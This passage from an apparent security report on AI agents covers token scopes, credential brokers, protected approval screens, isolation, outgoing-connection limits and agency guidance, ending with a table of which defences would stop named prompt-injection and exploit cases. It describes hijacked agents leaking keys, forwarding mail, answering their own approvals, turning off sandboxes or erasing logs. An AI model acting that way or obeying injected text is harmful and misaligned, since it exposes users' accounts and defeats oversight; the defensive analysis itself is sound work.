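Permissions can also accumulate. If an agent needs a scope that its token lacks, the program asks for a new token that covers the old scopes as well:

S(next) = S(previous) ∪ S(needed now)

The symbol ∪ means that a scope in either set is included. An agent that reads files in the morning and deletes one at noon may have a token that allows both all afternoon. The user doesn't have to approve the same access again, but a prompt injection that afternoon can use all the access the agent has needed that day. A cautious developer would start a new session, with a new token, for each task.

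Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that MCP's development kits are downloaded over 400 million times a month, four times the rate at the start of the year. Download counts don't measure how many servers check a token's audience. Even a server that follows every rule cannot distinguish a request the user wanted from one caused by prompt injection in an email.

### Credential brokers

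A credential broker keeps secrets out of the agent's reach. It is a separate program, preferably on a separate machine, that handles all of the agent's requests to outside services. The agent sends each request without a token. The broker checks that the agent may contact that service, adds the token, forwards the request and returns the reply.

In Comment and Control, Guan made a coding agent print the API key from its own environment. If a broker had held the key, the agent would have had none to print. A broker would also have withheld the Google tokens that the skill printed into the model's context, and it would withhold the passwords that agents give to phishing sites. The environment variables that the intruder copied from Sysdig's Langflow decoys would have contained no keys.

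The broker has to restrict each secret to a set destination. Otherwise, an agent hijacked by prompt injection could get it to add the Gmail token to a request to an attacker's server. AgentCore's metadata service, by contrast, gave credentials on request to the agent itself, which could then send them anywhere.

A broker cannot stop an injected agent from misusing the access it has, so it can become another confused deputy. If the planted email causes the inbox agent to forward the user's password-reset messages, the agent sends an ordinary request and the broker adds a valid token. An intruder on the agent's server can also send requests through the broker until someone disconnects the server.

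A broker can at least allow less than the token does. With n8n's overly broad Gmail credential, it could forward only requests that read messages and limit how many messages the agent may read per hour. These limits would apply regardless of what the model wrote.

Like a secrets manager, a broker is an attractive target because it gathers many credentials in one place. Neither NIST nor the other agencies discussed below give figures on how often companies use brokers for agents or how many thefts brokers prevent.

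### Commands and approvals that a web page cannot forge

In ClaudeBleed, another extension's script sent commands from inside a page. Neither an origin check nor a secret inside that page can stop a script from doing this.

The assistant must therefore take commands only from pages where other extensions cannot run scripts. Chrome normally prevents one extension from running scripts in another's pages, such as its side panel. If Claude for Chrome started tasks only from its panel, a script on claude.ai could not start one. The panel's code must come with the extension, because loading a web app from the vendor's site may reintroduce the problem, as happened with Gemini's panel in Chrome.

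If Anthropic did this, it could no longer put a button on its website that starts the assistant. The change also would not have stopped the calendar invitation that took over Comet's agent, because the injected text arrived in content the user had asked the agent to handle.

Approval requests can catch some of the remaining attacks if each approval covers one stated action. Before the agent sends an email, the software records the recipient, text and any attachments and shows them to the user. The approval works once and expires soon after it is given. If the agent changes the recipient, it has to ask again. European banks already follow a similar rule for online payments, where each authorisation code works only for a particular amount and payee.

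In ClaudeBleed, the user would have had to approve the specific file and outside address rather than give a general "Yes, proceed." But the software can show those details only if it has them. An email tool has a field for the recipient, whereas an assistant that operates a website by clicking may have only a button's label. An exact record of a click on LayerX's renamed "Share" button would have been as misleading as the button's new label.

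A precise approval request also doesn't protect the user if an attacker can answer it, as Weizman's script did with Claude Dispatch. The request has to appear somewhere that no web page or other extension can draw or click, such as a desktop window or the user's phone. Claude for Chrome's side panel is some evidence that this helps, because LayerX could get past it only by using the mode that skips approvals. Choosing that mode therefore needs the same protection as approving a request.

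A well-protected approval screen doesn't help if users approve everything. NIST compares this to attacks in which someone with a stolen password sends the victim repeated login prompts until they accept one. To reduce interruptions, NIST suggests letting users approve a plan for the whole task. It also warns that an agent could ask for a password through elicitation, an MCP feature for asking the user a question.

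### Closing the server

A server that requires login by default refuses anonymous requests to any address a developer hasn't deliberately made public. With this default, Langflow's code checker would have required a login from the start, and anonymous attackers could not have exploited CVE-2025-3248. If automatic login had also been off, exploiting the upload flaw CVE-2026-5027 would have required a real account.

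It would not have stopped Ni8mare or the attacks on Langflow's public flows, because both used addresses that owners had deliberately opened to the public. It also would not have stopped attacks through CVE-2025-34291, which used the session of someone who had already logged in.

Isolating the agent limits what an intruder can reach after getting in. An operator can run the agent in its own container or virtual machine, under an account with few rights, and keep other systems' files and keys out of that environment. Making the program's own folders read-only also helps, and would have blocked one way of getting a misplaced file on a Langflow server to run as code.

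Isolation fails if developers leave a way around it, as they did with Semantic Kernel's file-transfer functions and Cline's shared cache. Operators have to check what crosses the boundary, including credentials and shared files, and make sure the agent can't turn off the sandbox.

Limits on outgoing connections let the server contact only a list of approved addresses. A short list would have stopped Sysdig's decoys from contacting the first attackers' server and the malicious Trivy release from sending out stolen secrets. The limits should also cover internal addresses, because AgentCore's web-fetching tool could reach the metadata service inside its own machine.

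The limits fail when the attacker can use an approved route, such as Guan's GitHub comment or the chat window in Attias's attack on n8n. They also suit browser assistants badly, since an assistant that can open only a dozen sites is of little use for browsing.

### What the agencies recommend

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced joint guidance on agents from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US). The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. One of its examples of excessive permission is an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

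Much of the guidance matches the protections above. Each agent should have its own identity and keys, use credentials that expire when the job ends, and supply fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call. The system should check permissions on each request as well as at startup. Checking every request would also have closed the OpenClaw connections that stayed open after an owner replaced a device's token.

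The agencies want the system's designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need approval. They suggest requiring approval for outgoing network connections, system resets and the deletion of critical records. Agents should also have no write access to their logs, so an agent compromised by prompt injection cannot erase the evidence.

The guidance lists dozens of recommendations without ranking them, so a small team will struggle to know where to start. The suggestion to have a second agent check new tasks against policy is one of the weaker ones, because a prompt injection that works on one model may also work on another. The agencies cite no trials of their recommendations, and concede that current evaluation methods can make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. For threat modelling, they refer readers to OWASP, a non-profit that publishes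 lists of common software risks, including a 2026 top ten for agents.

NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens on 15 September. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens*, reports that access tokens should last no more than an hour, must specify their audience, and must never appear in logs. For systems of moderate importance and above, the keys that sign tokens must be in protected hardware or isolated storage, not on the server that uses them. Under this rule, Attias could not have got n8n's signing key just by reading the server's files.

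The guidelines are voluntary and mainly concern US federal agencies, cloud providers and their customers, so few people who run n8n themselves are likely to follow them. They cover the tokens agents use but not the wider risks of giving agents access, for which NIST and CISA are still working on guidelines. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued NIST's blog series on the subject in October.

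The same month, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with highly capable agents. It defines an incident as a significant action that neither the operator nor an adversary told the agent to take. Obeying an injected email therefore does not count as an incident under this definition, though the advice on preserving evidence and shutting agents down would still be useful.

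None of these documents measures how many organisations follow the advice or whether those that do have fewer break-ins.

### Which protection would have stopped which attack

The entries below are inferences from how each attack worked. Nobody has repeated the attacks with these protections in place.

| Protection | Would have stopped | Would have limited | Would not have stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
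| OpenID Connect publishing, with stored tokens turned off | Cline's unauthorised release | LiteLLM in March, unless the scanner could request a token | LiteLLM in October; Trivy's moved tags |
| Tokens tied to a key (DPoP or similar) | OpenClaw's token leak; Langflow's forged refresh (CVE-2025-34291) | AgentCorruption | Ni8mare; the Comet calendar attack |
| Device-bound browser sessions | None of the main cases | Malware that copies login cookies | ClaudeBleed; Dispatch; CVE-2025-34291 |
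| MCP's audience rules | MCP servers forwarding a caller's token | Theft of a token from one MCP server | Comment and Control; the Comet calendar attack |
| Credential broker | The key theft in Comment and Control | Langflow's public-flow attacks; AgentCorruption | The Comet calendar attack |
| Commands only from the extension's own panel | ShadowPrompt; ClaudeBleed; the simulated click | BragJack, if the panel loads no web app | The Comet calendar attack |
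| Approval of one action on a protected screen | Dispatch, if the user refuses | ClaudeBleed; the Comet calendar attack | Any attack on a user who has turned approvals off |
| Login by default | Anonymous use of Langflow's code checker (CVE-2025-3248) | Langflow's upload flaw (CVE-2026-5027) | Langflow's public-flow attacks; Ni8mare |
| Isolation | None of the main cases by itself | Langflow's public-flow attacks; Semantic Kernel's city-name flaw | Cline's shared cache; AgentCorruption |
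| Limits on outgoing connections | The malicious Trivy release's uploads to its lookalike address | Langflow's public-flow attacks; AgentCorruption | Comment and Control; Ni8mare |
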